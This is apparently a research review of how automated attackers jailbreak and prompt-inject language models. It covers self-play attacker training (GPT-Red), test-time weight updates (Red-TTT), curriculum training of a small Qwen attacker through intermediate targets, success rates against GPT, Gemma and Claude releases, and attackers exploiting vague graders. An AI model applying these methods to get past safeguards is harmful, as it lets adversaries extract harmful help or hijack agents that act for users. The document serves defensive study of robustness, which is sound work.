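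The experiment has two practical advantages over most jailbreak studies. The attacker tries to make the target take a random, mostly harmless action, so an attacker model presumably has less reason to refuse. Software can also compare the target's action with the intended one, argument by argument, so the experiment doesn't need a judge model to decide whether an answer was harmful.

The prompt injection study by Kurakin and colleagues does not directly test the jailbreaking curve. To resist prompt injection, a model has to tell its user's instructions apart from somebody else's, while to resist a jailbreak it has to refuse its own user. Training can improve one ability without improving the other. The study also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so its results describe the models, not the products people use.

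### Equal progress and old targets

If the curve is roughly right, attackers' success depends on which targets they face. The table uses the median formula to predict success rates for attackers and targets at three levels of ability.

| Attacker's score | Target at 0.80 | Target at 0.90 | Target at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 62% | 31% |

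When the attacker and target improve by the same amount on the logit scale, the gap between them stays the same and so does the success rate. That is why the diagonal from top left to bottom right is 31% throughout. If every developer improved its models at the same pace, the newest attackers would do no better against the newest targets than older attackers did against the targets of their time.

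A model already in use stays at the same capability level unless its developer updates it. In the first column, the figure for a target at 0.80 rises from 31% to 87% as new attackers appear, although the target has not changed. Hagendorff and colleagues call this "alignment regression". The capability-gap study provides much better evidence for it than theirs because it compares attackers of many capability levels against the same targets.

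Panfilov and colleagues are especially concerned about open-weight attackers for this reason. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a new open model and use it to attack every older system still running. The strongest open models usually trail the strongest closed ones, so the curve predicts that they will struggle against the newest closed targets. Companies that still use a model from a year or two earlier are at greater risk.

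An adversary may not need to run the strong attacker against the old target. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking that includes its own experiments, took messages that attacks had produced against one model and tried them on others. For several methods, including PAIR, the messages worked more often on the second model than on the first. The survey attributes this to the messages having been developed against stronger safeguards than the second model had. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red's attacks also succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

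Kritz and colleagues reported a rise in self-attack success rates, which is some evidence against the prediction that success stays constant when attacker and target improve equally. On the curve, a model attacking its own copy always has a capability gap of zero, so its success rate shouldn't change. However, newer J2 attackers may just have been more willing to attack. Repeating the self-attack test with unlocked models from several generations would show whether attack skill was also growing faster than resistance.

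The prediction also assumes that developers keep putting as much effort into safety as they did for the targets in the study. A capable model trained carelessly could be much less robust than predicted, and one trained unusually well could be more robust, as Meta's early Llama models were. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compared how much attackers and defenders gained from additional compute. In all the models it covered, attackers gained more than defenders did by using the compute for adversarial training, though the trend for larger models left open the possibility that defenders would eventually have the advantage.

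Jailbreaks can become more dangerous even if their success rate stays constant. HarmBench measures only whether the target tried to help, and a model with a capability score of 0.95 can usually give better help than one with a score of 0.80. If attackers keep breaking the newest models on 31% of requests, each harmful answer will become more useful to the attacker as the models improve.

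## Attackers trained for the task or able to revise their own methods

The capability curve uses a model's score on a general exam to predict how well it attacks. Training a model specifically to attack may barely change that score, so the curve can leave out most of what the training adds. A general model learns about persuasion, software and other models incidentally, whereas an attacker in training is rewarded when a target complies, so it practises attacking directly.

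OpenAI found that earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Its largest attempt to do better is GPT-Red, announced in July 2026. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it to attack, using about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

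Most of the published results concern prompt injection. OpenAI uses the term "indirect injection" for the kind described earlier, in which the hostile text is in material that an agent reads. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text, hoping to override the application developer's instructions. As in jailbreaking, the user is the adversary, but the rule under attack may be as trivial as a ban on one word.

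### Self-play between attacker and defender

In self-play, models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red's opponents are target models that OpenAI calls defenders, because they learn during the contest too. As *GPT-Red* describes it, each round of training has five steps:

1. A program chooses a defender, an ordinary task for it, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack.
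2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. Both sides receive rewards, and the program updates both models.

When GPT-Red revises an attack, it can sometimes see everything the defender did after reading the draft, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Outside attackers rarely get this much information. A predecessor of GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's browser agent and had access to the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents this access as a deliberate advantage over outsiders.

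In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rose when it found a new kind of attack and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly every version of the defender, including earlier ones. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker became good at beating the defender it had trained against but did worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on one style of attack.

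Self-play with a single defender often caused the same narrowing, so OpenAI used many defenders. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the other eight. The attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's weaknesses. This may be why training helps so much. A general model can also probe its target, but nobody has rewarded it for probing well.

Training against a self-play attacker also made defenders more robust, and did so faster, than training against a fixed attacker, even one that could test and revise its drafts.

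### Rewards, and how OpenAI filtered out cheating

For prompt injection, the attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

The attacker could succeed by changing something a real adversary couldn't change, so OpenAI lets it edit only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and sometimes also limits the length or format of the text. Programs and language models check each submission, and an invalid attack gets no reward.

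In the jailbreak tasks, the attacker's reward depends on how harmful the target's answer is. An attacker could earn it by writing the harmful material itself and asking the target for a trivial change, such as a translation. The answer would look very harmful but tell the user nothing new. OpenAI rejects these attacks, along with any that don't look like a plausible user conversation. Jailbreak studies whose judges see only the target's answer could easily count attacks like the translation request as successes.

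The filters don't catch everything. Some of the direct injections that OpenAI has published count as successes only because the automatic grader recorded a violation when the target had arguably followed a vague instruction. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. A high success rate on those tasks partly reflects badly specified rules, although a real application with badly specified rules would have the same problem.

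### GPT-Red against people and an untrained copy

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios by recreating a public competition from late 2025 in which people had written indirect injections. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*.

A large part of that gap seems to come from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did much better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The human figure comes from attacks that people had already written for the competition, and OpenAI didn't match their effort to GPT-Red's. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it may have attacked GPT-5.1 in training, because OpenAI trained it against a range of past models.

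OpenAI also warns that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would never produce. The competition fixed the scenarios in advance, so people had little chance to show this strength.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more useful for judging what the training added. The two models started from the same weights, and OpenAI mixed ordinary training tasks into GPT-Red's programme to preserve its other abilities, so they would probably score similarly on a general exam. However, GPT-5.5 has ordinary safety training and may have refused or only partly attempted some attacks, and OpenAI gives no refusal rate for it. Some of GPT-Red's lead could therefore come from greater willingness to attack rather than greater skill, a problem that also affected the early jailbreak studies.

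Another experiment suggests that skill accounts for much of GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5. Both models tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios, with three runs each. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. A general reluctance to attack should have slowed GPT-5.5 on the easier scenarios too.

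GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that practising on a simulation can be enough to compromise a deployed agent.

General models can still discover attacks without this training. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found injections that make an agent pass the same injection on to others, so far only in training environments. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, attributes several of them to a GPT-Red-style attacker built on GPT-5.4 mini. An ordinary GPT-5.5 working in a coding program found another, which led its target through several steps.

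### How much GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the results are impressive. Against the hardest class of direct injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the competition, once OpenAI had corrected a grading error. (People had written those attacks for older models, so they had no chance to adapt.)

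OpenAI had GPT-Red attack each new release afresh, starting with GPT-5.3, and GPT-Red's success rate fell every time, to below 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6. The near-doubling on older GPT-5 models, mentioned earlier, came from replaying attacks that OpenAI had stored during GPT-Red's training. Newer models aren't always more robust, since the newest of three Claude models was the least robust in the earlier outside test.

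OpenAI had been using weaker versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, so earlier GPT models weren't an untreated control group either. The fall in attack success reflects several rounds of this training, along with everything else that changed between releases.

The best-known figure, a 0.05% failure rate, applies only to direct injections against Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6. For indirect injections, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These are rates per attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, at least one of 25 would succeed 62% of the time at a rate of 3.77%, and about 1% of the time at 0.05%.

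GPT-5.6 did worse on a deliberately hard set of tests. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and left some kinds of task out of training entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. That is a large improvement against attacks it had never seen, but a determined adversary would presumably use the stronger attacks.

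A model can also look robust because it has become less helpful. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. Outsiders can't repeat the robustness tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

### The missing jailbreak results

These figures for GPT-5.6 don't measure jailbreaking. GPT-Red was trained on jailbreaks in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, but OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on them and gives no success rate.

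OpenAI says that intensive automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and that it improved GPT-5.6's safeguards against cyber abuse partly by covering them. It doesn't say whether GPT-Red found them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from human red-teamers, but this result doesn't show that self-play caused the improvement.

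Self-play may be harder to apply to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. In many injection tasks, a program can check whether the target leaked a file or broke a formatting rule. Scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the answer gives real help with something harmful, and an attacker that trains against a judge for long enough may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. GPT-Red is good evidence that attack training works when success is easy to verify, but only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

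### Updating the attacker during an attack

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides more direct evidence from a much smaller attacker. While working on a jailbreak, this attacker learns from its failures by updating its own weights after every round (TTT stands for test-time training), whereas PAIR's attacker only rereads its failures.

For each harmful request, the attacker writes 120 messages, by default in 15 rounds of eight. After each round, the software scores the target's answers and adjusts a small add-on to the attacker's weights. The scores are graded rather than pass/fail because all eight messages may fail on a hard request, and identical scores would give the attacker nothing to learn from. The adjustment strongly favours the best messages, since a single success is enough. The software resets the add-on for each new request.

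The control was the same attacker with the same 120 messages and no updates. Updating raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. The rate rose in all 12 combinations of target and starting attacker, by 9 to 23 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues built every attacker on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One starting attacker was the ordinary model, and another, Jailbreak-R1, had already been trained on jailbreaks with reinforcement learning. The third, which is not in the table, used a program that rewrites requests. Comparing the ordinary model with Jailbreak-R1 gives a fairly clean measure of what attack training adds to a model of fixed size.

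| Target | Ordinary model, no updates | Ordinary model, updates | Jailbreak-R1, no updates | Jailbreak-R1, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 70.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.0% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% |

Averaged over the four targets, the ordinary model succeeded on 38% of requests, and with both kinds of training it succeeded on 79% using the same number of messages. The two kinds of training seem to teach different things, since updating helped Jailbreak-R1 nearly as much as it helped the ordinary model.

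None of these targets is among the strongest closed models of late 2026. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, gpt-oss-20b is a small open model, and gpt-4.1-mini is a small commercial model from 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from 2026, is the closest to the frontier. The capability curve predicts that a 7B attacker would have very little chance against it, but even the ordinary model reached 27%. The large number of attempts and DeepSeek's own safeguards must explain part of the mismatch.

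The same HarmBench classifier helped to train the attacker and to judge the final results, so the scores need some caution. Hu and colleagues had a Gemini model regrade the ordinary model's attacks, and Red-TTT still did better. They also report that, with updating, the attacker succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests on which the control had failed. Those figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, since a second run of the control would have succeeded on some of those requests too. The overall success rates don't have this problem.

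Red-TTT also seems sensitive to its settings. With the ordinary model attacking Llama-3-8B, changing almost any single setting cut its success rate from 66% to between 46% and 56%, close to the control's 49%. When it did work on that pairing, though, a fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many messages to do as well.

PAIR and TAP did much worse than resampling with the same attacker and budget, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that updating the attacker's weights is a better way to use feedback than having it reread its failures. That may only be true of small attackers, since a 7B model probably isn't very good at working out from a transcript why it failed. OpenAI found that a more capable attacker with fixed weights did better by repeatedly revising one attack than by making the same number of independent attempts.

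Coding agents can also improve attacks by searching for new methods, as in AutoRISE and Claudini, so a successful attack doesn't have to use a method that people designed.

### What hardening costs an attacker

If a target resists every attempt, an attacker can't learn from it. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, ran into this in September when they tried to train a small attacker to make prompt injections against GPT-5.6. The attacker was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It learns by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, so it needs at least one of each. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both is

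1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of eight attempts and a success rate of 5%, about a third of the groups are useful. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% are. If no attempt succeeds, the attacker learns nothing, however long the training runs.

Two existing methods for training attackers had no success against GPT-5.6 Terra. Yin and colleagues instead trained the attacker on easier targets first. They tested it on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection tests for AI agents, and measured its success both on a single attempt and on the best of ten.

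| Targets used in training, in order | Success on Terra, one attempt | Success on Terra, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

After training only on the weak GPT-5 nano, the attacker failed against Terra almost every time. Adding Luna as an intermediate target gave it enough occasional successes to keep learning. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5 nano cut the eventual ten-attempt success rate on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%.

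This is good evidence that hardening a target makes it more expensive to train an attacker against it, because someone has to find suitable intermediate targets and pay for extra rounds of training. The cost wasn't prohibitive, though, since a university team managed it with a very small attacker and ordinary access to the models. OpenAI itself sold the intermediate target the team needed, Luna, alongside Terra. Any developer that offers models with different levels of robustness may also be giving attackers intermediate targets.

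The trained attacker also worked on models it had never trained against, so one training run can serve for many targets. Yin and colleagues tested it on six such models. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 95.4% of the tests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the least resistant of the six, 47.3% on the newer GPT-6 Luna, and 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the most resistant. Before training, the same Qwen model had succeeded 0.2% of the time on one of the six and never on the other five.

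In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded on 2.94% of attempts against Luna and 3.32% against Terra. The small Qwen attacker did far better against both, succeeding on 69.6% of single attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. Luna was much more vulnerable than Terra to the Qwen attacker, but the two were about equally vulnerable to GPT-Red.

The tests differ in their scenarios and in how much reasoning the targets did, and the Qwen attacker had trained on one of AgentDyn's three subject areas. But versions of the attacker also did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark they hadn't trained on, where single attempts succeeded 41.7% of the time against Luna and 10.4% against Terra.

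The order of training probably matters most. GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red after GPT-Red had finished training, and the Qwen attacker then learned to beat the finished GPT-5.6. A low success rate for GPT-Red shows how well GPT-5.6 learned to resist that attacker, but a new attacker could still succeed more often. OpenAI could test this by training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and measuring its success again.

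### Defenders and outsiders

The argument that automated attackers mainly help defenders depends on the advantages a developer has when attacking its own model. The developer can give its attacker the target's private reasoning, use far more compute than most outsiders, and fix weaknesses before release. Better general models also make better starting points for the next attacker. OpenAI doesn't expect to ever solve prompt injection completely, and aims to keep making attacks harder and more expensive.

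The results on GPT-5.6 partly support this case. Before any special training, the small Qwen model failed against both Luna and Terra. Two training methods that had worked on weaker targets also failed against both. An outsider with no experience of training models would have got little from them.

The opposite worry is that trained attackers will spread. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason, but outsiders don't need it. Hu et al. and Yin et al. have both released code, and their attackers are small enough to run on modest hardware. These attackers start from open models that apparently don't refuse the work, so frontier models' refusals give no protection.

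A company that sells access to a model could watch for the large number of failed attacks this kind of training produces. That helps less if the attacker trains on one company's model and then attacks another's. If the target is an open-weight model, the attacker can do all the training in private, and the developer can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

Updating a commercial model may not be enough to stop an attacker trained against the previous version. Yin and colleagues further trained their attacker against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its ten-attempt success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without more training, the same attacker still succeeded 73.9% of the time against Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

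On this evidence, trained attackers help defenders most when the defender keeps training after release, because outsiders can keep practising attacks on a model for as long as it is in use. OpenAI describes doing this for its browser agent, using each newly discovered kind of attack to train the next version. Few other developers could afford a run on GPT-Red's scale. Yin and colleagues suggest using their attacker to train more robust models, and a published attacker may be the best one available to smaller companies.

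## Tests of successive model releases

Developers release new models every few months, and each one can serve as a target or as an attacker. If success rates rise as newer models replace older ones in both roles, attackers are pulling ahead. Kritz and colleagues made the first attempt to track this in the J2 study, where they had models attack copies of themselves and plotted the results by release date.

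### Models attacking their own copies

Kritz and colleagues selected 50 HarmBench requests for this test, mostly about weapons, cybersecurity and illegal activity. The attackers had up to ten cycles per request and had to invent their own strategies, and o3 judged the results. The 12-month rises mentioned earlier, 28% for Claude models and 66% each for Gemini and OpenAI models, come from this test.

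Kritz and colleagues don't say whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. In February, Sonnet-3.5 jailbroke itself on 14.5% of requests. A relative increase of 28% would bring that to about 19%, while an increase of 28 percentage points would bring it to 42.5%.

The three reported rises seem more likely to be in percentage points. With 50 requests, every success rate is a multiple of two points, and so is the difference between any two rates. All three rises are even numbers, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't apply if the rises come from a trend line fitted through several models. Each developer's trend is based on only a few models. The OpenAI models that Kritz and colleagues list came out between August 2024 and April 2025, a shorter period than the 12 months they mention.

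Even with exact numbers, a rising self-attack rate would be hard to interpret, because attacking skill, resistance and willingness to attack can all change at once. Willingness alone can have a large effect. For example, if a model produced a usable attack in 30% of its cycles and each usable attack had a 10% chance of working, it would succeed on about 26% of requests within ten cycles. A successor with the same skill and resistance that produced a usable attack in 90% of cycles would succeed on about 61%.

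Kritz and colleagues tried persuasion conversations of different lengths and found that GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-pro agreed to attack after fairly short ones, while Sonnet-3.5 needed much more persuasion. They then used the longest conversation for every model, which should have reduced the differences in willingness but probably didn't remove them.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 did much better at jailbreaking themselves than GPT-4o did, probably mostly because they were better attackers. GPT-4o wrote poor attacks but was an easy target for other J2 attackers, so its low self-attack rate can't have come from strong safeguards.

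The Claude trend is less clear. Sonnet-3.5 was already a good attacker in February and failed against itself because it was a hard target. A later Claude model could have scored higher against itself by attacking better or by resisting less, and the self-attack rate doesn't show which.

### Three comparisons that give different answers

A researcher has to change the attacker and the target one at a time to separate their effects. The success rates in this table are invented to show how the same results can support three different conclusions.

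| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 15% |
| New attacker | 80% | 40% |

Someone who tests both attackers on the old target will report that attacks have become twice as successful. A developer who tests the old attacker on both targets will report that its new model is far safer. Someone who tests each attacker on the target from its own generation will report no change. All three reports would be correct, but only the last describes the balance between attackers and targets of the same generation. A self-attack rate also describes this balance, using the same model as attacker and target.

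Using an "old attacker" can also mean either replaying messages that worked on an earlier model or letting the earlier attacker start afresh and adapt to the new target. Replaying takes less compute but is a much weaker test of the target.

### New attackers on old targets

The best-studied comparison tests newer attacker models against models already in use. The capability-gap study, the J2 results from May 2025 and GPT-Red's results on older GPT-5 models all suggest that a model becomes easier to jailbreak as newer attackers appear.

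An attack developed against a newer model won't necessarily work on an older one, though. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. For each generation, an evolutionary search repeatedly altered and recombined attacks and kept the ones that scored best. Mitra ran the search three times per model and replayed the attacks collected from each generation on the other three.

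Attacks developed against later generations got harmful answers from Gemma 1 only 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% for attacks developed against Gemma 1 itself. Gemma 1 answered about half of the attacks developed against later generations, but the judge rated few of those answers harmful. An old model may answer an attack and still be too weak, or too confused by the message, to give the attacker anything useful.

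The experiment used the same search method throughout, so it compares attacks made for different targets, not attackers of different ability. Its results are consistent with the finding that better attackers do better on old targets. However, messages that worked on other targets can fail on an old one, so an adversary may have to run the new attacker directly on the old target.

### Old attacks on new targets

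In the other direction, Mitra found that attacks from the three earlier generations succeeded only 1.4% to 2.8% of the time on Gemma 4. When the same search started afresh on Gemma 4, 12.3% of the attacks it kept succeeded. Testing Gemma 4 only with old attacks would have underestimated its vulnerability by a factor of at least four.

Part of this gap comes from selection, because a search keeps any attack that works on its own target, including attacks that exploit quirks no other model has. But an adversary can run such a search too, so the higher figure is more relevant to security.

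The success rates for fresh searches also didn't fall steadily from one generation to the next.

| Model | Release | Fresh search | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 2024 | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 2024 | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 2025 | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 2026 | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable model in every run, and also the most vulnerable to plain requests. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best. Three runs per model are too few for statistical significance, and a larger model confirmed only 74% of the "harmful" verdicts from the small model used as the judge. The results are still some evidence against assuming that a newer and larger model will be safer.

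Developers replay old attacks partly to check that they have fixed known weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test using a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models including GPT-Red had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused far more consistently than its predecessors. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so Astra can't have done well simply by memorising that attacker's style.

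The comparison with earlier models is biased in Astra's favour, as OpenAI partly acknowledges when it calls the earlier models' lower scores expected. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, independently of each other. If a tester collects only prompts that the old model failed on, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on about 10%, so the new model will look ten times safer even though the two are equally robust.

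OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built these tests like the fixed set in the system card, some of that increase is due to selection. Selection probably doesn't explain all of it, since OpenAI also reports gains on other tests.

*GPT-Red* reports that common robustness tests no longer distinguish between recent models, because OpenAI's latest ones get nearly perfect scores. Developers therefore have good reason to build harder tests from attacks that worked on the previous model. To compare the old and new models fairly, they could also collect attacks that beat the new model and try them on the old one.

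Outside researchers have found a similar fall. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), an attack that had worked on the leading models of May 2026 was much less effective on the later GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still sometimes succeeded. The researchers had reported the attack to developers in the meantime, so OpenAI may have fixed this particular weakness, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been more robust in general, or both.

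In the same follow-up, OpenAI's filters blocked two older attacks before they reached the model. Deployed products may filter both inputs and outputs, and tests of the model alone leave these filters out.

Resistance to prompt injection has also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. In a separate test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from earlier in 2026. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 27.0% on Sol and 8.5% on Astra.

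The small Qwen attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on the previous generation of models did considerably better than these replays, succeeding in nearly half of its tests on GPT-6 Luna. The numbers aren't directly comparable because Luna and Astra are different models and the tests differ. But a low success rate for stored attacks evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate for an old attacker that can write new attacks.

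### Three Claude models under automated attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the most detailed outside test of recent releases and the source of the figures given earlier for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It first reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June, and later added Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which is not affiliated with Anthropic. The lab develops HackAgent, the open-source attack software used in the study, so it has some interest in showing that such testing finds problems.

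The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the attacker was an unlocked version of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model run on the lab's own computers. For Fable 5.1, Franco used an unlocked version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Because both attackers were unlocked, refusals on their part shouldn't have affected the results much, but neither was a frontier model.

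Franco used four kinds of attack. TAP ran for three rounds of at most 12 messages each, and PAIR ran eight streams of up to 12 rounds each. In PAP, the attacker rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive and gets no feedback. The fourth kind disguises the request using fixed rules, such as encoding it, and doesn't use the target's answers.

During an attack, a model scored the answers and flagged possible successes. Five judge models then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. The June version used three judges, one of which approved almost everything. Regrading with the new panel cut TAP's success rate on Opus 4.8 from 11.5% to 8.5%.

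| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. The attacks that still worked rephrased the request to fit a more acceptable context. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message worked nearly as well as a tree search.

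Just over half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first of its three rounds. Franco concludes that more effort helps an attacker little, which seems too strong given only three rounds with a mid-sized attacker. J2 attackers never succeeded in their first cycle but eventually got some targets to comply with most requests. A better test would give a stronger attacker many more rounds against the same Claude models.

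Franco's summary that these models remain "reliably breakable" is also debatable. Each of these attacks would usually have failed to get the answer to one particular request. The rates give much more reason to worry about someone who would accept any harmful answer, since that person could get hundreds of them cheaply.

### Did Claude's robustness move in both directions?

Franco concludes that robustness can rise and fall between successive releases. The combined success rate of TAP and PAP was 5.76% on Opus 4.8, between the 2.72% and 8.19% reported earlier for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rates for individual categories varied more.

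| Harm category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairly reliable because both were tested with the same attacker, requests and judges. Fable 5 did better no matter how many of the five judges had to agree. However, the different names suggest that the models may belong to separate product lines, so this may not be a comparison between two versions of the same product.

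The fall in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco tested Fable 5 with an older attacker and Fable 5.1 with a newer Qwen model. Some or all of the rise in attack success could come from the change of attacker. Franco says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question, but has not done so.

Franco gives some reasons to think the target changed too. A better attacker should help with every kind of attack, yet success rose about 18-fold with PAP and less than twofold with TAP. But a better writer might well help PAP more, because PAP depends entirely on one well-written message, while TAP can recover from a poor start. An 18-fold rise still seems large for two models of similar size from the same family.

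In the child safety category, TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1 even though the attacker was newer, so Anthropic had probably improved the model in that area. But PAP's success rate in the same category rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, so the combined rate hardly changed. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in the other nine categories.

Fable 5 also benefited from answering less often. It gave a non-empty reply to 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates are much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's rates still differ widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

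Franco treats the TAP difference as mostly an effect of refusals and the PAP difference as a real loss of robustness. An empty reply gives the attacker nothing, so this distinction matters less for security than it does for ordinary users, who may also get no answer to harmless requests. Franco didn't test harmless requests, so the study can't show whether Fable 5 was better at recognising attacks or just more reluctant to answer.

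Anthropic's published results for a related model, Mythos 5.1, are consistent with this. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic also says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is compatible with Franco's figures, since an attack can succeed on 8% of ordinary harmful requests without meeting a developer's definition of a critical jailbreak.

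It is reasonable to conclude that a newer Claude model isn't always harder to jailbreak. It is much clearer that robustness declined from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 than how much it declined, and the evidence that it improved in some areas at the same release is thin.

### New attackers on the newest models

Developers' own tests come closest to pitting the newest attackers against the newest targets. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI used attackers that could question the model over several turns and change their approach after each answer. These attackers were quite different from the ones used in Astra's training. OpenAI counted Astra as having resisted only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed.

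Astra did better than earlier models in this test. Unlike the fixed prompts, the attackers could adapt to each target, so the selection problem is much smaller. The result is probably the best public evidence that robustness to jailbreaks improved between two OpenAI releases in 2026. But all the targets faced the same attackers, so the test can't show whether attackers improved as much in the same period.

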